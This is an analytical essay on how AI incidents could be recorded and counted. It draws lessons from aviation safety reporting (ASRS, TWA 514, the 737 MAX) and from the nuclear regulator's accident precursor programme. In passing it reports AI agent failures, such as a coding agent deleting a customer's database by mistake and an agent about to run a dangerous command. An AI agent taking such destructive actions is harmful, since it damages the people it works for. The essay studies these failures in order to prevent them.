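Governments could collect the data themselves, but McGregor expects them to find security data politically easier to gather than harm data. They have decades of practice coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies and the public broadly accept that they benefit from this work. A government list of harms, by contrast, could help people sue powerful companies. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission won the authority to publish such data on ordinary products only after a struggle, and opponents still contest that authority. McGregor therefore recommends starting with AI security incidents and broadening the collection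 later.

Collecting only security incidents may well be the most that is politically achievable, but it would skew the record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Only two of the 199 that came from vulnerability reports to vendors involved actual harm, compared with 87 of the 92 safety failures with no attacker. Part of this difference is a selection effect, because a failure without an attacker seldom becomes public unless it does some damage. Still, a government that collected only security incidents would miss cases such as a coding agent deleting a customer's database by mistake.

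### Failures that are hard to see

Automated monitors detect ordinary cloud failures from signs such as timed-out requests and rising error counts, but a chatbot's wrong answer arrives on time and in good grammar, so they can miss it. In Microsoft's data, people reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors caught the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the immaturity of generative AI services. Nearly 46% of these services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for something else. Their monitors also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for other cloud services.

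The data end in February 2024, and monitoring has probably improved since then. The 38.3% is also a share of detected incidents, so it excludes those that nobody noticed. The figure is still worrying because users can report only the failures they recognise, and someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject will have trouble spotting a wrong answer.

The same model may serve a hospital and a homework app, often through several companies. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single company can then see every sign of trouble. The hospital may have a patient's complaint while the developer has the model's logs, and neither may realise that the complaint and the logs concern the same failure. Pooling the logs would help, but logging more user data increases the risk to privacy, even after companies remove the names.

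A reporting law cannot recover information that was never recorded or no longer exists. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to find out what made them hard to record. Customers may have altered the system, its logs may not have captured the relevant inputs, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Laws also depend on people to carry them out. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites an International Civil Aviation Organization paper on 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023. Only 57% had a published final report, even though international rules call for an investigation.

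AI's part in an event can be just as hard to determine. A system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues argue that sometimes nobody can establish this. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, but it is unclear how many of those families they would have accused anyway. When harms are diffuse, it can be hard even to find a victim. In one AIID entry, YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was injured, though the effect on an election could be serious.

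### One incident or thousands?

The AIID counts the Dutch scandal as one incident, though an editor could just as reasonably have counted one for each family. Paeth and colleagues add that the start and end are unclear, because nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued as children went into foster care. Car crashes have clear dates, but it is still hard to decide what counts as one incident. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while another entry covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

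Counting database entries can greatly understate the number of harmful conversations. In a search for self-harm conversations, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the AIID's twelve entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. The OECD monitor, by contrast, can count the same event more than once. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so an article that appears weeks later can become a new event. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, Mengesha and colleagues found only three individual cases among the monitor's 77 matches for 2025.

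The number of recorded events, *n*, has no fixed meaning until someone chooses what counts as one event, and the right choice depends on the use. An analyst estimating a failure rate needs to count every occurrence, while an analyst listing risk scenarios needs only one good description of each mechanism. A record would serve both purposes if each entry described one mechanism and gave the number of known occurrences, with a range where the number is uncertain.

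### Is the record thin because disasters are rare?

AI's public record may instead be thin because the technology is young and has caused few severe accidents. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and AI agents with real authority are newer still, while aviation has had a century of crashes to learn from. If so, nobody is hiding much and the record is roughly accurate.

The public record of the worst AI failures is probably thin partly because few have happened. If an AI system obviously caused a crash that killed a hundred people, reporters and investigators would be there within hours, so the small number of such entries is some evidence that such events are rare. It is weaker evidence about severe harms that are spread over many people or in which AI's role is easy to miss. Companies discovered some of the agent incidents disclosed in 2026 only after a delay.

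Rarity explains much less of the rest of the record. After screening out hazards and merging duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues still counted 9,001 incidents in the three main databases from January 2016 to September 2026. Most of these incidents lack an explanation, but if failures were rare, one would expect people to study each of them more closely, as they do with plane crashes. Near misses are also scarcer than one would expect if failures were simply rare. Safeguards that work most of the time should produce more near misses than cases of harm, but CSET's annotators found the opposite in the AIID entries they labelled. The AIID's narrow rule on near harm accounts for some of the shortfall, and AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

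AI failures are underreported partly because the technology is new. New services have immature monitoring, as at Microsoft, and a new industry has no settled habit of reporting, so the record can be thin even when the technology fails often.

A random audit would be the most direct way to tell whether AI failures are underreported or rare. Reviewers would draw a sample of, say, 10,000 agent tasks, check each for failures, and count how many of the failures anyone had reported. If they found 20 failures and only one had been reported, the reporting rate would be about 5%. If they found hardly any failures, the case for rarity would be much stronger, at least for failures common enough to turn up in a sample of that size.

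A new reporting duty would also help show whether incidents are going unreported. If the count jumped within weeks of the duty taking effect, while the technology and its use stayed much the same, similar incidents had probably been happening all along. The AIID ran a small version of this test by accident when it searched local news in Kosovo, because the added cases came from looking harder.

The remaining method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals and needs two separate lists of the same kind of event. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ events and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

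*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one list has 60 events, another has 50, and 30 appear on both. The first list includes 30 of the second list's 50 events, or 60%, so it probably includes about 60% of all events. Since it has 60 events, the total is probably about 100. The two lists together contain 80 different events, so about 20 are on neither.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, and the AI databases are not. The AIID and the OECD monitor both rely on news coverage, so they tend to include and miss the same events. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records through 17 channels and merged duplicates to get 487, but they warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using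 the method on incomplete logs of agents' actions, though all of its data are synthetic.

Bird-strike reporting shows how more varied sources can add to the record. Wei and Heim describe how at least ten other reporting channels supplement the FAA's main one. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had also filed. An AI equivalent might compare a developer's logs with complaints made to its business customers and with hospital or police records. For most AI products, only the developer and its business customers could supply the logs and complaints.

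## How did aviation build its record of accidents and near misses?

Bird-strike reports are a small part of US aviation's safety records. There are four main kinds of record, and each tends to leave out something that another includes.

| Record | Who or what supplies it | Best at catching | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Independent investigators | Causes, in depth | Events that did not end in an accident or come close enough to prompt an inquiry |
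| Mandatory reports | Airlines and other operators | Listed events, such as a fire in flight | Anything not on the list |
| Confidential voluntary reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Mistakes and misunderstandings, explained by the people involved | Events that nobody noticed or wanted to report |
| Routine flight data | Recorders on the aircraft | Small deviations, along with the number of flights | Why the crew did what they did |

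Investigations produce the most detail but cover the fewest events. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could freely criticise other agencies, including the FAA. The board lets outside experts and interested parties take part in its investigations. Wei and Heim write that this makes companies more willing to cooperate, since they also gain access to the information. In a suit for damages, US law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence, though they can use the facts it collected.

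Annex 13 sets the basic rules for accident investigations worldwide. The country where an accident happens must investigate it, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. The annex makes prevention the only purpose of an investigation and rules out assigning blame.

Mandatory reports cover more events in less depth. Operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain listed incidents, such as a flight control failure. Airlines must also report specified mechanical failures to the FAA within four days. A list is fairly easy to enforce, but it covers only the events that regulators anticipated. If a crew misreads a chart, flies too low and lands safely, they may not have to report it.

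Voluntary reports fill part of that gap. Wei and Heim count at least eight FAA programmes for different groups of staff. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, in the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) a committee from an airline, a union and the FAA reviews employees' reports and tries to fix the problem instead of punishing the employee. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports from anyone and is the scheme that other industries most often try to copy.

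Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) can find events that people don't notice and so can't report. Under such a programme, an airline collects data from ordinary flights and searches them for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. A Department of Transportation rule stops the FAA from using an approved programme's data against the airline or its staff, except over criminal or deliberate acts. Even so, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines typically show the FAA trends at quarterly briefings without handing over the data.

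Automatic recording also supplies the exposure that voluntary reports lack. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of ground surveillance at four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but aircraft at Atlanta came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times, compared with six times at Minneapolis. Atlanta also had almost four times as many aircraft interactions, so its rate per interaction was slightly lower. (The Georgetown summary puts Atlanta 31% higher, which its own figures do not support if interactions are the measure.)

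### The close call before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. When it was 44 nautical miles from the airport, a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer to the runway. On the way down he noticed the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby stretch, but decided it did not apply to his flight. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

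Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. According to *Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting, that crew had good weather and could see the mountain.

The NTSB's accident report, which FAA (2022) reproduces, shows that United contacted the FAA as well as warning its own pilots. This complicates the usual account, repeated in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. United's crew had used the airline's new anonymous reporting programme, and the airline then contacted the FAA at the Dulles tower. United's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance only about 30 miles out, and would watch the flights on radar unless they were busy.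 United also showed the approach to several of its pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it had no need to recommend anything to the FAA, and sent its crews a notice about checking minimum altitudes.

So the news left the airline and reached one local office of the regulator. United seems to have treated the descent as one crew's misreading, when the wording of the clearance was a hazard for everyone. TWA and the US Air Force had both already told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret "cleared for the approach". About half an hour before the crash, another crew was unsure about a similar clearance and asked the controller for the minimum altitude. The NTSB report lists the FAA's failure to resolve the terminology as a contributing factor. Witnesses also told the board that pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

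The FAA announced its own reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots did not trust it, and NASA took over and began operations on 15 April 1976. FAA's *NASA Reporting* attributes much of the system's success to an advisory committee of aviation groups that helped design it from the start.

### One report, from filing to database

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes flying through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy Californian airport by mistake. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and he understood that he was cleared to enter. The mistake had no consequences, and he filed a report with ASRS.

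If he filed the same report today, he would fill in a form online or on paper, with his name and contact details on a strip at the top. Two NASA analysts would read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise problems a clerk would miss. If the controller had also filed a report, NASA would combine the two into one record.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA may send an alert, with identifying details removed, to whoever might be able to fix the problem, but it cannot order a repair. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert, about a mismatch between two navigation charts, led to a promise to correct them.

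Analysts choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the pilot to clear up details, because a short written account often leaves out the reason for a mistake. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, as the pilot's proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff code the report under a standard set of categories, remove anything that could identify those involved, check the result, add it to a public database and destroy the original. After that, nobody can ask the pilot another question. The NTSB faced the same limit with the anonymous windshield report in 2006.

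The reward for filing is limited immunity. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the licence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
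- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they learned of it or should have.

The contents of the report have separate protection, in that the FAA cannot use them for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached, sending reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. The FAA can also act on evidence from other sources. If a controller had reported Accascina's error, the FAA could have opened a case, and Accascina would have needed his stamped strip. Each person has to file separately. In *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, Gilbert (2007) warned captains that they could not obtain immunity for a first officer by mentioning that officer in their own report.

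By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA says the system now generally receives over 10,000 a month. ASRS had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In the system's first quarter of operation, 1,464 reports led to 130 alerts, or about one for every 11, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The share could have fallen without reports becoming less useful, because airlines now forward many reports from their own programmes, several people may describe the same event, and pilots have a reason to report any slip that could make them lose their licence. But the lower share does make the total of 2.3 million reports a poor guide to how many hazards NASA has found. Without a reporting rate, the total also cannot be used to estimate how often mistakes occur.

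### Did reporting make flying safer?

NASA says the reports contributed to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, and the early development of equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

Much else changed over the same period. After TWA 514, the FAA rewrote its procedures for approach clearances, gave controllers an automatic altitude alarm, and ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning equipment, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to hit terrain. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a page on the lessons of the crash, ranks the warning equipment as the most significant result. It says the equipment and its successor helped cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in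 20 million, but NASA has no comparable figure for the effect of reporting.

It would be hard to measure how much the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has improved safety. Pilots at every US airline have been able to use it since 1976, so there is no group of similar airlines without it for comparison. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of other safety measures. For example, a report might help engineers improve a warning system, and the lives saved would then be credited to the equipment. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* attributes the industry's safety to technology, operating practices, regulation and a professional workforce, and reports could have influenced all of these. Accidents are now so rare that it takes a long time to tell from them whether a safety programme works. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation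 Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that analysts have therefore looked for earlier signs in less serious events.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) comes closer to testing whether safety improves after accidents and near misses, using data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Its model accounted for lasting differences between airlines, so that a carrier with a permanently better record would not distort the result. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, but they improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious.

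Madsen explained in the Georgetown summary that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that had already caused accidents, but otherwise tended to treat the safe outcome as a success. The summary's example is Southwest Flight 1455, whose pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000. Similar approaches had worked before, but this time the plane ran off the end of the runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

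Madsen and colleagues studied near misses in general and did not measure the effect of ASRS, but their result suggests when a reporting system is likely to help, and it fits the case of TWA 514. United knew about its crew's descent and judged that no wider change was necessary, so a national system would have helped only if an analyst had judged the danger differently than United did. This supports NASA's practice of having experts read every report. It also supports pooling reports, because what looks like one crew's mistake may look like the result of a bad chart once three crews have made it.

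There is good evidence that individual reports have led to repairs, but very little on how many crashes those repairs prevented. The fall in aviation deaths doesn't prove that incident reporting works, because a great deal of engineering also contributed to it.

### The warnings about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the fuselage, and a false reading from it could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. This led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

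Several people had recorded parts of the danger before the second crash, some of them before the first. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. The US House transportation committee investigated the aircraft and reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld this result from the FAA.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down, flew on and landed safely. They recorded this near miss in the maintenance log within hours, but the entry was too thin to use. Indonesia's accident investigators found that it mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning, which had gone on for the whole flight, and the fact that the crew had switched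 off the motor. Mechanics and the next morning's pilots needed those two details most.

After the first crash, the FAA sent pilots emergency instructions and allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That averages one every few years over several decades, which may have made a wait of some months look tolerable, but the next crash came about three months after the estimate.

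The estimate also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the new instructions correctly. At 90 in 100, the same calculation would have given ten times as many crashes. When the FAA made the estimate, two crews were known to have faced the fault in flight, and one of them had crashed. The new instructions should have improved the odds, but two cases gave little reason to expect 99% success. US pilots had doubts too, and in November 2018 one captain told ASRS that the MAX's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient".

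By then an accident had happened, and the FAA knew of a fault and had an alarming forecast. The agency needed a rule for when to ground an aircraft, and more reporting would have added little.

The same problem appeared near Washington's Reagan National airport, where an Army helicopter and an airliner collided in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB later reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have analysed this data before the collision. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a National Academies examination had found persistent gaps of the kind that contributed to the collision.

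Confidentiality can make it harder for outsiders to notice such a cluster of close calls. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order shielding data that companies and other groups volunteer through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a joint safety partnership. The public will generally be unable to obtain this data through freedom of information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order does not shield reports of possible crimes, falsification, recklessness or substance abuse. The FAA argues that participants would otherwise withhold information, which is plausible given what happened in 1975. It may still publish anonymous or combined figures, and doing so regularly would at least let others check whether it had missed another cluster.

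### Rail, and whether the model would work for AI

Aviation authorities abroad have copied ASRS, starting with the UK in 1982 and Canada in 1985. The International Civil Aviation Organization now has rules on voluntary reporting in Annex 19. Wei and Heim write that the model "has not succeeded elsewhere". That is too strong if "elsewhere" includes these schemes, although their existence does not prove that they work well. The best-documented attempt to copy ASRS outside aviation has gone badly.

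That attempt is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for US railroads, which NASA also runs in much the same way. Yet by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railroads had joined, according to a government audit that Wei and Heim cite, and some companies withdrew because they thought the scheme ineffective. *Voluntary Reporting*, an early study by the Federal Railroad Administration, had found that railroad unions were interested in a trial but managers were cautious. In January 2024, nearly a year after one of its trains derailed and spilled toxic chemicals in East Palestine, Ohio, Norfolk Southern became the first of the largest freight railroads to take part, starting with a trial for about 1,000 workers.

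The difference is probably due to who can punish the person reporting. Pilots worry about their licences, and the FAA can promise not to act against those, so one agency could give pilots across the country the protection they wanted. Railroad workers also have to worry about their employers, so C3RS needs each company to agree not to discipline people who report, which meant hundreds of separate agreements.

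AI looks more like rail in this respect. AI engineers have no government licence to lose, so the FAA's offer would mean nothing to them. They might fear being fired or breaching their confidentiality agreements, and their employers might fear lawsuits, which ASRS does not protect against. A government could offer AI companies legal protection, but forgiving a large company is a much bigger concession than forgiving a pilot who misheard a radio call. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would find such protection hard to accept.

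Wei and Heim give further reasons for doubt. Competition may discourage AI companies from sharing, and the companies have been reluctant to reveal details of their models and training data that an investigator might need. General-purpose AI can cause harm in many industries at once, so a reporting scheme would have to deal with far more organisations than the FAA does. ASAP depends on unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation between companies and their regulator helped in aviation, but it could also lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

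These obstacles are not equally serious. The lack of unions is an obstacle to copying ASAP, but ASRS accepts reports from individuals without a union's involvement. Airlines also compete with each other, but they may find it easier to share information because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether, whereas an AI company might hope to win customers from a rival whose model fails. The AI company's incentive could change if one failure damaged trust in the whole industry.

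Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI incident reporting than in aviation. Thousands of airline flights take off in the US every day, so a report with the names and flight number removed could have come from many different people. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of a training failure might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. Publishing less detail would protect the person reporting, but it would produce more of the thin entries that public AI incident databases already have.

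Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without a report from its pilot. A pilot who enters the wrong airspace and says nothing may be caught anyway, so the promise of immunity gives pilots a reason to report. With AI, outsiders often don't know about an incident until the provider tells them, so staying silent is safer for the provider. Accascina replied that a common system of record would still be better than none.

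There is still a fairly good case for trying a voluntary scheme, because it could collect what news reports and mandatory rules tend to miss. An engineer might explain that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline, or that someone spotted a dangerous command just before an agent ran it. Such accounts would be most useful for understanding human and organisational causes. Investigators would usually need the company's logs to explain the model's own behaviour.

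Accascina argues that individual reports should stay confidential while the lessons become public. He also argues that the scheme needs a neutral public body like NASA, and he finds no such body in SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing AI failures. If the scheme accepted reports directly from employees, it would not need to sign up each company, but the law would have to protect those employees from dismissal and from claims that they had broken a confidentiality agreement. Near misses would be the easiest place to begin, because a company has less to fear from a lawsuit when nobody has been hurt. Wei and Heim also found a consensus in the safety literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

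## How does nuclear power use small events to estimate the risk of a meltdown?

Aviation authorities study close calls mainly to find things to fix. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also estimates a conditional core damage probability for the more serious close calls at reactors. This is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage, given what had already failed. Core damage means that the fuel has overheated badly enough to break down, and a meltdown is its most severe form.

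The idea came out of an argument over the Reactor Safety Study, which in 1975 used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also recommended using more data from working plants and applying the study's methods to precursors as they occurred, according to Sattison (2004) in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, but one of the most important precursors in the industry's history had already happened by then.

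### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost part of the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and stuck open. The reactor was losing cooling water, but the gauge the operators relied on showed the level rising, because boiling elsewhere in the system was pushing water towards the open valve. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were adding more. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a backup valve. The core was unharmed because the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so there was little heat to remove.

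Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, recognised the danger. In February 1978 one of them proposed telling every plant with a similar reactor when it was safe to shut off those pumps. The proposal stalled inside the company, and the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania never received the instructions. On 28 March 1979 a Babcock & Wilcox reactor there lost its water supply at close to full power. The relief valve stuck open, the same kind of gauge misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency pumps. Nobody closed the backup valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

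The story resembles that of TWA 514, except that United had misjudged its own close call. At Babcock & Wilcox, someone understood the danger and wrote down the remedy, but the company did not pass it on. An official inquiry into Three Mile Island, quoted in the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), called for both the industry and the NRC to evaluate operating experience systematically.

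### From an event report to a probability

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979. The programme could use existing reports, because US rules require a plant to file a licensee event report, normally within 60 days, whenever a safety function fails or the plant departs from certain conditions of its licence. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". The NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant, so it can easily detect a missing report, and the penalties for not reporting are severe. The reporting rate, *r* in the earlier formula for failure rates, is therefore close to 1 for events that the rules cover.

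Reactor operators report events to the NRC, which can also punish them. The same arrangement failed with American pilots, who would not admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It probably works better for reactors because a broken pump leaves physical evidence and there are only a few dozen sites to watch. The NRC also keeps the study of events somewhat separate from enforcement. In 1998 its commissioners moved the precursor programme to the agency's research office and told it to stay independent of licensing.

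Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria. They keep an event if the reactor shut down with complications, the plant lost its outside power supply, or a safety system failed for more than a short time. They also keep any other event they judge could have led to core damage. They reject about 85% of reports.

An analyst then maps each remaining event onto the plant's event trees. The analyst counts whatever failed during the event as failed, but gives everything else its usual probability of failing, *even if it worked*, because the aim is to find out how much the plant was relying on it. Finally, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the paths to core damage.

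Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The core would overheat only if the other generator also failed, with a probability of 0.01, and so did a pump that runs on steam and needs no electricity, with a probability of 0.003. If the two failures are independent, the conditional core damage probability is

0.01 × 0.003 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. The NRC calls an event a precursor at one in a million or above and a significant precursor at one in a thousand or above, so this event is a precursor but not a significant one. If the second generator had failed too, only the steam pump would have stood between the plant and core damage. The result would have been 0.003, and the NRC would have had to include the event in its reports to Congress.

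Many precursors are faults that caused nothing dramatic, such as a generator that would not have started if the plant had needed it. The analyst calculates how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If a broken generator adds 0.00002 per year to that probability and stays broken for 94 days, the increase is 0.00002 × 94/365, or about 5 in a million. A fault that lasts a few hours adds almost nothing. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled half of a cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC did not count the event as a precursor.

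Faults that overlap in time need particular care, as Davis-Besse again shows. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If the lid had given way, the plant would have needed its emergency injection pumps, and later the sump that collects spilled water for reuse. But *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2004) reports that the pumps had a design flaw and that debris could have blocked the sump. An analyst who scored the lid alone, assuming the pumps and sump were as reliable as usual, would have missed much of the danger. The NRC's preliminary analysis put the combination in the range of a significant precursor.

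That analysis did not go out for review until September 2004. The programme aimed to finish within a year. Its earlier delays had been much longer, and it did not complete its analysis of events from 1982 and 1983 until 1997. An estimate that arrives 14 years after an event can still improve a risk model, but it is too late to serve as a warning.

This method requires a model to map the event onto. The programme began with two sets of event trees, one for each of the two main types of US reactor, and took until the mid-1990s to develop models of individual plants. Anyone applying the method to an AI system would first have to draw event trees for it.

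### What the programme found in 2024

The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. The first screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth precursor, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, had no event report and reached the programme only through an inspection finding. Most of the precursors involved emergency diesel generators. One of the ten was a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 in July, with a conditional core damage probability of 4 in a million.

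Another event at Waterford shows why these counts should be read with care. In March a transformer caught fire, the reactor shut down, and part of the plant lost its outside power. The NRC calculated a probability of 6 in a million, higher than at South Texas, yet did not count the fire as a precursor. After an unexpected shutdown, the threshold is the larger of one in a million and the risk the plant would face from a standard loss of cooling equipment, which at Waterford was 18 in a million. The rule keeps routine shutdowns off the list, but it also means that when two plants have equally dangerous events, only one of the events may be counted as a precursor.

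From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. It found no statistically significant trend in their overall rate during the decade, and concluded that its oversight and the plants' own risk management remained effective. The data support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because with an average of about seven precursors a year, chance alone could produce anything from three to thirteen in a year. A moderate rise in the true rate could therefore easily go unnoticed.

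Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk from all of them. A safety manager could therefore eliminate dozens of precursors and barely change the risk. The smaller events are more useful for finding weak components. Generator failures caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the decade, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. That trend was not statistically significant either, but it can help inspectors decide what to check. The NRC told Congress that no event at a commercial reactor in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for its report on abnormal occurrences, a report that would include any significant precursor.

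Inspections supplied the risk estimates for about half of the decade's precursors, and the NRC is now cutting back on inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reported a staff proposal in February that could reduce direct inspection hours by 38%. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners approved significant changes that spring, assuming that every operating reactor would keep at least two resident inspectors. Plants must still file event reports, so the NRC should still learn of most precursors. It is more likely to lose detail about causes and to miss cases, such as the Waterford generator, that have no event report.

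### Was the first estimate too high?

The programme was also meant to produce a figure for the whole industry. If an analyst adds up the conditional core damage probabilities of all the precursors in a period and divides by the reactor-years *T* in that period, the result estimates the core damage frequency:

core damage frequency ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *T*

The first report, published in 1982, began with about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. Sattison gives the resulting estimate as 0.0023 per reactor-year, or about one in 430. This was nearly 50 times the figure in the Reactor Safety Study. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities had founded after Three Mile Island, published a rebuttal arguing the estimate was far too high.

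The critics probably had a point. The early event trees were generic, so they could miss backup equipment that a particular plant had. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* that the sum can also count the same risk more than once. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1 because the core was damaged, but if the relief valve had closed, the same initial fault would have been a minor event.

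To see how the error arises, suppose 1,000 faults each test two independent safeguards, and each safeguard fails one time in ten. Both fail in 10 cases on average, so the correct estimate is 10 core damage accidents. A precursor analyst would score every event by treating failed safeguards as failed but giving the ones that worked their usual one-in-ten chance of failing.

| What happened | Events | Probability given to each | Sum |
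|---|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards worked | 810 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| One failed | 180 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Both failed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 36.1 |

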